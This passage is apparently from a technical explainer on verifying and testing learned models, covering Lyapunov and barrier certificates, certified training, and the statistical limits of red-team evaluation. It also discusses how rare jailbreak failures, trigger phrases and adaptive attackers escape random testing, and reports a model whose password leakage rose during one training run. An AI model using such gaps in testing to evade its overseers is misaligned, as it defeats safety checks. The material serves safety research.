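The property then holds for every input in the stated set. Nothing follows for inputs outside it.

The guarantee comes from the final check alone, because none of the proof's premises is about counterexamples. In the one-parameter model, θ = 1 meets the specification whether the learner reached it in three rounds or by a lucky guess. Counterexamples affect only whether training produces a model that passes the check, and how soon.

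Developers can therefore take counterexamples from any source. *Neural-NPV Control* uses gradient search during training because verifiers require a lot of computation. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, accept even false counterexamples, which can add rounds to the loop but can't make the final check wrong.

The third premise fails if someone rounds or fine-tunes the weights after the check, because the result is a different model. It also fails if the verifier runs out of time. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier for neural networks, returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that it returns "unknown" when it exhausts its budget, which proves nothing either way.

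### A Lyapunov function in three rounds

A *Lyapunov function* V is the counterpart of the control Lyapunov function described earlier, for a system with no control inputs left to choose. It proves that the system settles at a resting state x* if it meets three conditions:

V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and V̇(x) < 0 at every other state x

Here V̇ is the rate at which V changes as the system moves.

Take a weight on a slightly damped spring, with position p and velocity v. Its velocity changes at the rate −p − 0.2v. Let the candidates be V = p² + apv + v², which is positive away from rest whenever a lies between −2 and 2. Working out the rate of change gives

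V̇ = −ap² − 0.2apv − (0.4 − a)v²

Suppose the learner always proposes the middle of the remaining range for a.

1. It starts with a = 0, for which V̇ = −0.4v². The verifier returns p = 1, v = 0, where V̇ is zero instead of negative. At that state V̇ equals −a, so a must be above 0.
2. The learner proposes a = 1. The verifier returns p = 0, v = 1, where V̇ is 0.6. This state requires a to be below 0.4.
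3. The learner proposes a = 0.2. Now V̇ is never above −0.18(p² + v²), so the verifier accepts.

A random search would almost certainly have passed the first candidate, because it fails only where v is exactly zero.

The spring also shows why soundness, termination and the existence of a solution are separate questions. If the candidates had no pv term, V̇ would be zero whenever v = 0, so every candidate would fail even though the spring does come to rest. Rejecting every candidate therefore doesn't show that the system is unstable. Even when a valid candidate exists, a loop may never reach it, as happened with the loop that stayed below one half. Neither problem makes an acceptance less reliable.

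The fourth premise depends on the real spring. If its damping is 0.15 instead of 0.2, the accepted V still falls everywhere away from rest, but if it is 0.05, V rises at p = 0, v = 1, and the proof no longer applies.

In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao ran this kind of loop with a neural network as V and trained the controller at the same time. Their learner minimises the "Lyapunov risk", a measure of how far the conditions fail at the stored states. They call their searcher a falsifier, but it works as a verifier, since the system is provably stable once the searcher finds no counterexample. They applied the method to a pendulum, a path-following task, a hovering ducted fan and a three-link balancing robot. One NeurIPS reviewer objected that the paper doesn't address systems with unknown dynamics, such as a real robot. The fourth premise is the weak one for such systems.

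Most such proofs cover only a region of starting states. For a system that moves in steps, let g(x) be the state after x. Li and colleagues have the verifier check that every state x in a box meets at least one of two conditions:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, or
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) is also in the box.

The proof then covers the states in the box where V is below ρ. From any of these states, V shrinks by at least the fraction κ at every step, so the system cannot leave the region. Requiring g(x) to stay in the box prevents the system from jumping to states the verifier never checked.

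For continuous motion, the check usually leaves out a small area around the resting state, where V̇ is too close to zero. The theorem then guarantees that the system enters that area and stays there, which is slightly weaker than guaranteeing that it comes to rest.

### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* proves that a system never reaches an unsafe state. It is a function B that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones:

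- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state
- Ḃ(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0

A system that starts with B at or below zero would have to cross the surface B = 0 to become unsafe, but on that surface B is falling.

Peruffo and colleagues use Ḃ(x) ≤ 0 as the third condition, which is too weak. Suppose a point starts between −2 and −1 and moves steadily to the right, and the states between 1 and 2 are unsafe. The function B(x) = x³ meets their conditions, because both B and Ḃ are zero at x = 0, yet the point reaches the unsafe states. A sound verifier would accept this certificate, and the first premise would be false. Their training rewards a negative Ḃ, so this mistake seems unlikely in practice, but their final check doesn't exclude it. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues,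 2026) uses the strict inequality.

A round of Peruffo and colleagues' loop goes as follows:

1. The learner trains a small network on the stored states, starting with 500 or 1,000 random ones.
2. The verifier, a solver for formulas over real numbers, looks for a starting state with B > 0 or an unsafe state with B ≤ 0.
3. Only if there are none does it look for a state with B = 0 and Ḃ > 0, which is much the slowest part.
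4. If it finds a counterexample, the program scatters random points around it, moves each towards a worse violation and stores the results.

Most of the eight systems tested needed one or two rounds. A system that switches between two sets of equations needed eight, though the number ranged from one to ten over 100 repeats of the experiment. Systems with four, six and eight dimensions all took two rounds, but the total checking time rose from 0.17 to 1.3 to 75 seconds.

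Peruffo and colleagues compared their approach with sum-of-squares programming, a standard numerical method. It quickly produced candidate certificates for five of the eight systems, but because of rounding errors, these still needed a final check before they could count as proofs. When the researchers passed the five candidates to a solver, it proved one, refuted one and ran out of time on three.

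When dReal, one of the solvers used, reports that no violation exists, that result is correct, which is enough for a proof. A violation it reports may be slightly inaccurate.

### How large a network a verifier can check

Verification limits what such loops can handle. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that dReal can typically handle only three-dimensional systems or small networks. The paper's method trains the network so that fewer of its linear pieces meet the safety boundary, which leaves the verifier fewer pieces to check.

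In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) replace exact reasoning with linear upper and lower bounds on the network and its gradient. They compute these bounds over one piece of the state space at a time. If the bounds neither prove the conditions nor reveal a violation, the program splits the piece in two. The table gives their times for six systems.

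| Neurons in each hidden layer | Pieces examined | Linear bounds | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | No result |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | No result |

Where both methods finished, linear bounds were more than 300 times as fast, running on a modest graphics card. Network size is a poor guide to how long a proof takes, since networks with two layers of 64 neurons took anywhere from two seconds to 36 minutes. Bounds are loose where a condition is only just met, so those regions need the most splitting. The slack discussed earlier therefore also reduces the amount of splitting needed.

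α,β-CROWN also uses linear bounds and splitting, and can process tens of thousands of pieces at once. It begins with a gradient search for a counterexample, because one violation makes the rest of the check unnecessary. If the search fails, it computes bounds for the whole input set, and splits the set only if those are inconclusive.

The largest network in the table has about 66,000 weights. A language model with 8 billion has more than 100,000 times as many.

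### Training on a provable bound

A model can meet its specification and still be hard to verify. *Certified training* therefore minimises a provable upper bound on the violation instead of the loss at points found by a search.

The simplest such limit comes from *interval bound propagation*. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), it is at the core of all recent leading methods of certified training. Each interval has a centre μ and a radius r, and a layer with weights W and offsets b changes them to

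new μ = Wμ + b and new r = |W| r

where |W| contains the weights without their signs. An activation such as ReLU never decreases, so one can apply it directly to both ends of an interval.

Take again the network whose two neurons both compute max(0, x) for x between −1 and 1, but multiply the difference between them by a weight w. The satisfaction function is

f = 0.2 + w × (first neuron) − w × (second neuron)

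Since the neurons are identical, f equals 0.2 for every x and every w. The interval method proceeds as follows:

1. The input has centre 0 and radius 1, and so does the value entering each neuron.
2. ReLU turns the interval from −1 to 1 into one from 0 to 1, with centre 0.5 and radius 0.5.
3. The output has centre 0.5w − 0.5w + 0.2 = 0.2 and radius 0.5|w| + 0.5|w| = |w|.

The lower bound on f is therefore 0.2 − |w|. With w = 1, the bound is −0.8, so the check fails because the method has lost the information that the two neurons always have the same value.

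Training on counterexamples can't help here because there are none. Certified training lowers the possible violation, w − 0.2. Eight steps of 0.1 reduce w from 1 to 0.2, and the bound then proves the specification. The function hasn't changed, but it is now easy to verify. In a real network, smaller weights usually change the function, which can make the model worse at its task.

The other solution would be a better verifier, since the relaxation described earlier proves the specification for w = 1 after one split at x = 0.

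Li and colleagues describe certified training with linear bounds. They divide the input set into boxes and minimise the average of

max(0, −lower bound of f on the box)

If training can't raise the bound on some box to zero, they split that box. They also recommend adding a loss for counterexamples. They think training on counterexamples alone often needs a carefully chosen starting network and may produce a network that is hard to verify. They report that certified training of a controller for a two-dimensional quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, gave a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. They don't report the verification times or how much training each model received, so this result is encouraging but doesn't provide a general estimate.

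### When zero loss is the proof

Kranzlmüller and colleagues remove the separate check altogether. For a barrier certificate, they minimise the sum of three terms:

- max(0, ε − lower bound of B on the unsafe states)
- max(0, upper bound of B on the starting states)
- max(0, ε + upper bound of Ḃ), added up over pieces that cover the surface B = 0

None of the terms can be negative, so if they add up to zero, each is zero and all three conditions hold. ε is a small positive number that makes the inequalities strict. The surface B = 0 moves as the network trains, so at every step the program splits the state space again and discards the pieces that provably contain no part of the surface.

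The method produced a proof in all ten runs on each of 13 systems, which had two to nine dimensions. The comparison was with Fossil, a tool for the learner-verifier loop that, according to Abate, came out in 2021 and can now also design controllers. Fossil succeeded in every run on ten of the systems and in 70% to 90% of runs on the other three. The table shows average results for five of the systems.

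| System | Dimensions | Set-based training | Fossil | Fossil's rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s | 1.1 |
| Lyapunov | 3 | 2.1 s | 0.5 s | 1.3 |
| Peruffo (4D) | 4 | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 4.9 |
| Peruffo (8D) | 8 | 1.0 s | 47.7 s | 17.4 |
| Ratschan (9D) | 9 | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 1.0 |

Kranzlmüller and colleagues conclude that their method is faster than Fossil, but Fossil was faster on four of the 13 systems. Set-based training saves the most time when the loop would need many rounds, and little when the first candidate passes. The number of rounds also depends on the program and its settings. Peruffo and colleagues' original program needed two rounds on their eight-dimensional system in each of 100 runs, while Fossil averaged 17 on the benchmark taken from their paper.

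Putting the proof into the loss doesn't ensure that training finishes. In further tests, a purely linear network did not reach zero loss on the Exponential system within 10,000 passes. Neither did the larger networks when the coverings of the surface B = 0 were coarser. These failures show only that training found no certificate, since training with other settings proved the system safe.

### Certified accuracy on images

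*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes this kind of check for an image classifier. Interval bounds give a lower limit on the correct label's score minus each other label's score, and each limit holds for every allowed change to the image. If all the limits are above zero, the correct label is certified.

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which this check succeeds. It can only underestimate the true worst-case accuracy, because loose bounds miss some safe images. Accuracy under attack can only overestimate it, because the attack may miss a damaging change. The 65.88% that Gowal and colleagues reached on CIFAR10 is accuracy under attack, so that network's true worst-case accuracy could be lower but not higher.

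Certified accuracy can be far lower than accuracy under attack. *Quantum Interval Bound Propagation for Certified Training of Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) reports both for small quantum circuits that tell two handwritten digits apart. For one of the smallest circuits, certified accuracy was 0.99 points below ordinary accuracy. For the worst of the larger ones, it was 39.71 points below, while an attack changed accuracy by only 0.14 points. So for about 40% of the test images, neither a proof nor an attack settled whether the label was safe. These circuits are very different from the networks people use for photographs, so the size of this gap doesn't carry over, but bounds generally loosen in a similar way as a network grows.

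### What people have proved about sequence models

A model that writes text chooses each token, a word or part of a word, at random from a list of probabilities. A proof about it therefore usually concerns the probability of a good output. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, compute guaranteed limits on that probability. For a given input, they build a tree of possible outputs and cut off any token with a probability below 0.5%, as well as very unlikely or overlong paths. Then

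found ≤ true probability ≤ found + cut off

where "found" is the total probability of the good outputs in the tree. Suppose a model's next token is good with probability 0.9, bad with probability 0.096, and something else with probability 0.004. The tree omits the last case, so the probability of a good token lies between 0.9 and 0.904.

A violation in the tree proves a fault, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist. If the only bad token were the one with probability 0.004, the tree would miss the violation.

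Their first model plans the steps for manufacturing a part. It is a tiny version of GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 53 tokens, and there are only 7,840 possible parts. After training on 15% of them, the model made no mistakes on the test parts when it always chose the most likely token. When the model samples tokens instead, the proof guarantees a properly formed plan only 90.7% of the time. With 70% of the parts in training, the guarantee rises to 97.4%.

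They also checked whether the model puts shaping steps before finishing steps. After training on 30% of the parts, the model provably gets this order right at least 90% of the time for 97.1% of the test parts. After training on 50% or more, it does so for all the test parts.

The second model, which writes chemical formulas, has 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. Each of the 200 prompts took nearly nine minutes on a laptop. A chemistry program checked whether each finished formula described a possible molecule. For 110 prompts, the tree contained no valid molecule. For the other 90, valid molecules had an average probability of 8.4% and impossible ones 16.4%. The remaining 75.2% was in branches that were cut off or unfinished, so the true average probability of a valid molecule could be anywhere from 8.4% to 83.6%. The proof shows that the model has a serious fault,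 but it gives little information about how often the model succeeds.

The experiments stopped at a depth of 20, and longer outputs would widen these limits further. If a tree cuts off 0.4% of the remaining probability at each token, it has lost about 87% of the total after 500 tokens.

Text classification is easier to reason about because there is only one output. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) covers proofs that a model's label for a document stays the same when an attacker replaces words with synonyms. Random and deliberately harmful substitutions, tried as a check on the proofs, never gave a result worse than the proved limit. Such a test can expose a faulty verifier but can't prove that a verifier is sound.

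### Why "harmless" is hard to prove

A short program can check whether manufacturing steps are in the right order or whether a molecule is valid. No such program exists for checking whether an output is harmless, because the same instructions for mixing two chemicals can be useful to a teacher and dangerous when given to a poisoner, and the text alone may not reveal who is asking.

A developer could use a judge model as the program. The proof would then show that the replies pass the judge, including the harmful ones it wrongly passes. People could still disagree about which replies the judge should have passed, as they do about the written rules for chatbots.

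The inputs are a second difficulty, because a vocabulary of 2,700 tokens allows about 10³⁴³ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Spieker and colleagues could list every part their planning model might receive, but for the molecule model they checked 200 prompts and make no claim about the rest. A proof about a chatbot would have to cover enormous groups of prompts together, as interval bounds do for images. Interval bounds can do this because small changes to an image form a simple box, but the ways of asking for something harmful don't.

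### The case for wider use of proof

Researchers who expect proof to spread can point first to how much easier verification has become. Problems that took dReal ten minutes now take seconds, and certified training can produce networks that are even easier to check. Some networks also satisfy part of the specification by design. *PolarNet* (2026) cites several Lyapunov networks that, for any choice of weights, are positive everywhere except at the resting state, so that condition needs no check.

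Abate argues that pairing an imprecise learner with an exact verifier works surprisingly well on many kinds of problem, from stability to whether a program ever stops. He adds that physical systems urgently need methods that scale better. One proposal he cites drops the solver and relies on the training samples instead, which scales further but gives a statistical guarantee rather than a proof.

Spieker and colleagues add that a specification can be any program that passes or fails an output, not only a formula in logic. This considerably widens the range of provable properties, but still excludes those that only a person can judge.

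The most persuasive reply is that people don't have to verify the complicated model. Zhang and colleagues describe a filter between a controller and the machine. At each moment the controller proposes an action, and the filter carries out the nearest action that the barrier function allows. The proof concerns only the barrier function and the machine's equations, so it holds however large or unpredictable the controller is.

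The same arrangement could limit what an AI agent does with tools. Whatever the agent requests, a program between it and a bank account could provably block every transfer above a set amount, but not every transfer the owner would regret.

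## What can be concluded when the search finds nothing

No verifier can recognise every bank transfer that the owner would regret, so developers have to rely on a falsifier for requirements like avoiding such transfers. A search that finds no counterexample still supports a conclusion if the tests were drawn at random from the inputs the model will receive in use.

Suppose the model fails on a share p of those inputs. One random test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability

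(1 − p)ⁿ

A clean result becomes less likely as the failure rate p rises. With n tests, its probability falls to about 5% at p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean tests, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the discussion to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero.

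After 10,000 tests with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. A model at that limit would fail 300,000 times in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one failure per billion uses would take three billion tests with no failures.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a faulty model would pass every test:

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
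|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100. Sets of this size can reveal common failures but will usually miss rare ones.

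### What the tests have to be like

The upper limit on the failure rate assumes that the tests are independent. Developers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that passes one of them tends to pass the rest. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, Kaur's approximate correction treats 10,000 prompts as equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones. This raises the limit from 0.03% to 0.1%.

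The tests must also be drawn from the same distribution as real use. If a model fails on a kind of input that users send all the time but the tests almost never include, finding no failures in testing sets no limit on failures in use. Kaur compared two test sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real questions to chatbots and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. The comparison covers only ordinary use, since no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist.

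An attacker can change the distribution of prompts. If one prompt in a million makes the model fail, random tests would estimate the failure rate as one in a million, but an attacker who finds that prompt can send it every time.

Old counterexamples can't count as tests, because the model has been trained until it passes them. Even with new tests, a clean result is weaker evidence if the developer kept retraining and testing until one came up. Suppose 20 successive versions each fail on 3 inputs in 10,000, and each faces 10,000 new tests. Each version has a 5% chance of passing them all, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A developer who plans up to 20 rounds can account for this by taking 6/n instead of 3/n as the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean tests.

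The judge must also detect violations. If it misses 16.4% of them at random, as the judges in the jailbreak benchmark did overall, the upper limit on the violation rate after 10,000 tests rises only from 0.03% to 0.036%. But misses are rarely random. If a judge never detects one kind of violation, a clean result sets no limit on how often that kind occurs.

In most searches for counterexamples, each attempt builds on the last, so the attempts are not random tests. Kaur counts a campaign of a hundred linked attempts as a single trial. One such trial can provide strong evidence. If a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure to break a new model cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. It would take about 4,400 random prompts without a failure to get equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1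 in 1,000. But if the team instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, its failure to break the new one cuts the odds by only a third.

A red team can estimate the first of these rates by attacking models with known flaws. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often the attacks succeed.

### Random constraints instead of fresh tests

For some simple models, the learner can train on every random input it has and still get a guarantee. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved this for a method called the *scenario approach*. The problem must be convex, which means that the cost has no separate valleys and the parameters allowed by each input form a region without dents or gaps. The learner draws N inputs independently at random and finds the best parameters that meet the specification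 on all of them. If there are d parameters and V is the share of all inputs on which the result fails, then

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of N.

The one-parameter model has d = 1, so only the term (1 − ε)ᴺ remains, which gives the rule of three again. The learner sets θ to the largest of the N random inputs, and the model fails on the inputs between θ and 1. For N = 10,000, that gap is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. But the gap is almost never zero, so the model still violates the specification on some inputs.

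With ten parameters, a developer needs 2,942 random inputs to limit violations to at most 1% of inputs, accepting a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong. Limiting violations to at most 0.1% takes 29,513 random inputs.

The guarantee works because at most d of the constraints hold the solution in place, and removing any of the others would not change it. This leads to a simple bound in three steps:

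1. Pick any d of the N inputs and solve the problem with those alone.
2. If the solution fails on more than a share ε of all inputs, the other N − d inputs all pass with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ.
3. There are C(N, d) ways to pick the d inputs, so the total probability of a bad result is at most C(N, d)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ.

For d = 3, N = 1,650 and ε = 1%, this gives 48.4, which is useless as a limit on a probability because it is greater than 1. Campi and Garatti's formula gives about 0.00001 for the same case, and they prove that no better formula holds for all convex problems.

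The theorem doesn't cover counterexamples from a search, because the searcher chooses them to defeat the current model. Boetius and colleagues describe repair as a series of scenario problems, but with chosen inputs instead of random ones. In their example of an endless repair loop, the model still fails on 51% of inputs after 98 counterexamples. With 98 random inputs, the theorem would have limited the failure rate to about 3%. A better search could have finished in one round, so the number of counterexamples alone doesn't limit the failure rate.

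The theorem does not cover deep networks because their constraints are not convex in the weights. More than d inputs may then determine the solution, and gradient descent may not find the best one. Even if the theorem did apply, the formula would be useful only when N is larger than d, so a language model with 8 billion weights would need more than 8 billion independent random inputs.

Another problem arises when attackers react to the model, because the distribution then depends on which model the developer releases. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) studies this kind of dependence. Its bound covers a new decision under the distribution that the previous decision produced, but that distribution may shift again once the new decision takes effect.

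### Picking counterexamples from a random pool

Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, describe a loop that trains on severe counterexamples and still has a statistical guarantee, whatever the learner. It works as follows:

1. Draw a fixed pool of N random inputs and start with any model.
2. Run the model on the pool and pick the input where it violates the specification most.
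3. Add that input to the training list and retrain the model on the list.
4. Repeat until the model passes on every input left in the pool.

The final model depends only on the k inputs that the loop picked, so the others can serve as tests. The resulting limit ε on the failure rate depends on k, N and the accepted chance of error δ, and not on the number of weights. Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, give it as the solution of

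C(N, k)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ / Σ C(m, k)(1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ᵏ = δ/N, summed over m = k, …, N − 1

For a pool of 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the limit is about 0.045% if the first model passes every input, 0.22% after 10 picks and 1.3% after 100. Paccagnan and Tirlea also prove that no better limit is possible without further assumptions about the loop.

When a verifier checks the final model, the number of counterexamples doesn't affect the guarantee. Here each pick weakens it, so a counterexample that fixes many other violations means fewer picks, which gives a stronger guarantee and a shorter loop. The searcher may pick only from the pool, so it can't work as most red teaming does, by writing new attacks or altering inputs to make violations worse. The pool must also match the inputs the model receives in use, as with any random test.

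### A simulator with a missing wall

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) examines what can go wrong when random sampling replaces the verifier. In the paper, a language model writes a code world model, which is a program that predicts how a physical system moves. The developer accepts the program if it reproduces a sample of random runs, and a planner then uses it to choose actions.

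One of the systems is a cart on a track with a wall. A program that leaves out the wall is correct everywhere else. If a random run reaches the wall with probability r, then N runs all miss it with probability exactly

(1 − r)ᴺ

Aguilar Martín lowered r, the probability that a random run hits the wall, from 0.317 to 0.0024 by moving the wall further away. At the lower rate, there is a 79% chance that 100 random runs would all miss the wall, and it would take 1,247 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

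The track has a small reward on the left and a larger one on the right, behind a wall that the program leaves out. Only 0.24% of random runs hit the wall. But a planner using the program got pinned against it in every episode, losing almost everything it could have earned, because the planner looks for high rewards and the program wrongly predicted that it could reach the larger one. Aguilar Martín proved that one version of the acceptance test would catch certain errors in part of the state space, but that part contained only about 2% of the states and actions that the planner queried.

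A second sample helps if it is separate from the first. If the developer decides whether to accept a program using the same N runs that the language model used to write it, the test can't reveal a wall that those runs missed. Another M runs reduce the chance of missing the wall to (1 − r)ᴺ⁺ᴹ. With 100 runs in each sample and the wall at its furthest, that chance is still 62%.

A learner may replace one wrong rule with another even when the data contains a good counterexample. When the sample included contacts with the cart's wall, or with a similar stop on a pendulum, GPT-5.x models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts, but when the missing rule concerned a two-dimensional region, such as a disc, none of 156 attempts recovered it.

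Smooth models are easier to test by sampling. If the program and the real system both change by at most L per unit of distance, and they differ by η at some point, then they differ by more than a tolerance ε everywhere within (η − ε)/2L of that point. A large error therefore can't be confined to a tiny region unless L is large. Code has no such limit, because a single "if" statement can change the output abruptly. A chatbot that misbehaves only on an exact trigger phrase is similarly hard to catch with random prompts.

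### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three uses only whether each test passed. A chatbot that refuses a harmful request may have had a one in a thousand chance of complying, or one in a billion, and these probabilities are more informative than the refusal alone. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses them to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

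They calculate a score for each prompt from the probability p that it draws the unwanted behaviour:

ψ = −log(−log p)

They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. The points often fall near a straight line, and extending it gives estimates for rarer prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by another third each time prompts become ten times rarer, to −2.67 and then −1.78. The worst prompt in 100,000 would therefore have a p of about 1.7%, although 1,000 tests would probably have shown no failure.

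Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence, which takes far less computation than judging whole replies. The method also assumes that the larger set comes from the same distribution, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model.

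A later check by Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, was less favourable. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

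They identify two assumptions that can fail: that the line stays straight beyond the tested prompts, and that the test set includes the kind of prompt that causes the worst failures. They deliberately made the second assumption fail, using a model that had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. If ordinary prompts have little to do with attacks, no method that uses only ordinary prompts can forecast an attack's effect.

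Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small set and a large one, forecast the large set's worst scores from the small set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. This cut the squared error about 60-fold in the password task. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut it about threefold on the toxic prompts. This training needs a safeguard, because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without the safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

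In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show that checking one reply per prompt can miss many prompts that sometimes draw harmful replies. They sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful reply. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. A judge model labelled the replies, and with 10,000 replies per request, even rare false positives could account for part of the rise.

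They also found a way to estimate these small chances with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original model directly. They alter the model's activations to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful reply by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. If a reply has a probability of 0.5 in the altered model and 0.00005 in the original, it counts as 0.0001 of a failure.

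Small changes in wording changed the estimates by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the chance of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% in the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. Angell and colleagues could still use 30% of the prompts to forecast the worst case among the other 70%. But they split the prompts at random, so most of the 70% were probably rewordings of requests that also appeared in the 30%. Forecasting the worst case for new kinds of request would be harder.

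### When a stronger search follows a weaker one

Several defences described earlier did well in one test and much worse in the next. GAIRAT, which gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, lost its lead over ordinary adversarial training under an attack adapted to it, and Gemini 2.5 resisted old attacks far better than new ones. But DyART, which pushes the decision boundary away from images, remained robust under stronger attacks. In each case, the first test alone could not show whether the defence would hold up in later ones.

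A larger search gives better evidence, but there is still no clear point at which to stop. Nugent and Deng used about 150 million generated scenes to look for their vision models' worst errors. They note that a search that eventually covers every setting will find the worst scene, but they know of no limit on how long that takes. Because they can't tell whether their search has finished, they limit their claims to the worst case that the same search found for each model.

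The comparison between training methods is more reliable than the error levels themselves. On all four tasks, the worst error found rose more slowly for the proposed method than for any alternative as the attacks grew stronger. If the method's advantage had come from hiding failures from weak attacks, stronger attacks should have reduced it.

### Making attacks more expensive

Even when no search can rule out failure, a developer may still want to search for counterexamples and train on them, because each round can make the remaining failures harder to find. Contractors took about twice as long to get a description of an injury past Ziegler and colleagues' last filter as past the first. If each attempt to break a model succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so reducing p from 4% to 0.4% raises the average from 25 attempts to 250.

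How much this helps depends on what happens to the attacker after a failed attempt. If failures have no consequences, a program can make 250 attempts in minutes. If each attempt carries a 1% risk that the provider notices and closes the account, an attacker has a 78% chance of getting through 25 attempts unnoticed but only an 8% chance of getting through 250. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes the related point that, for AI agents, a clean test record limits the risk of a whole campaign only under some model of the consequences of failure. Training and monitoring therefore support each other, and a developer gets less from training without monitoring.

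There are two main objections. First, attackers can share what they find, so a prompt that took weeks to discover may take the next person no effort to use. The developer then has to notice the attack and train against it quickly, which means running the loop after release. Second, an attacker may be able to keep up using fewer resources than the defender, as Howe and colleagues found for text classifiers.

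The case for the loop is therefore strongest where a single failure does limited harm and most attackers give up early, as with insults or spam. It is much weaker where one success could be catastrophic, because a determined attacker can keep searching for a long time. Catastrophic failures are also usually the rarest in testing. By Kaur's figures, 299 random tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure if the failure rate is 1 in 100, but a rate of 1 in 100,000 requires 299,572 tests for the same chance.
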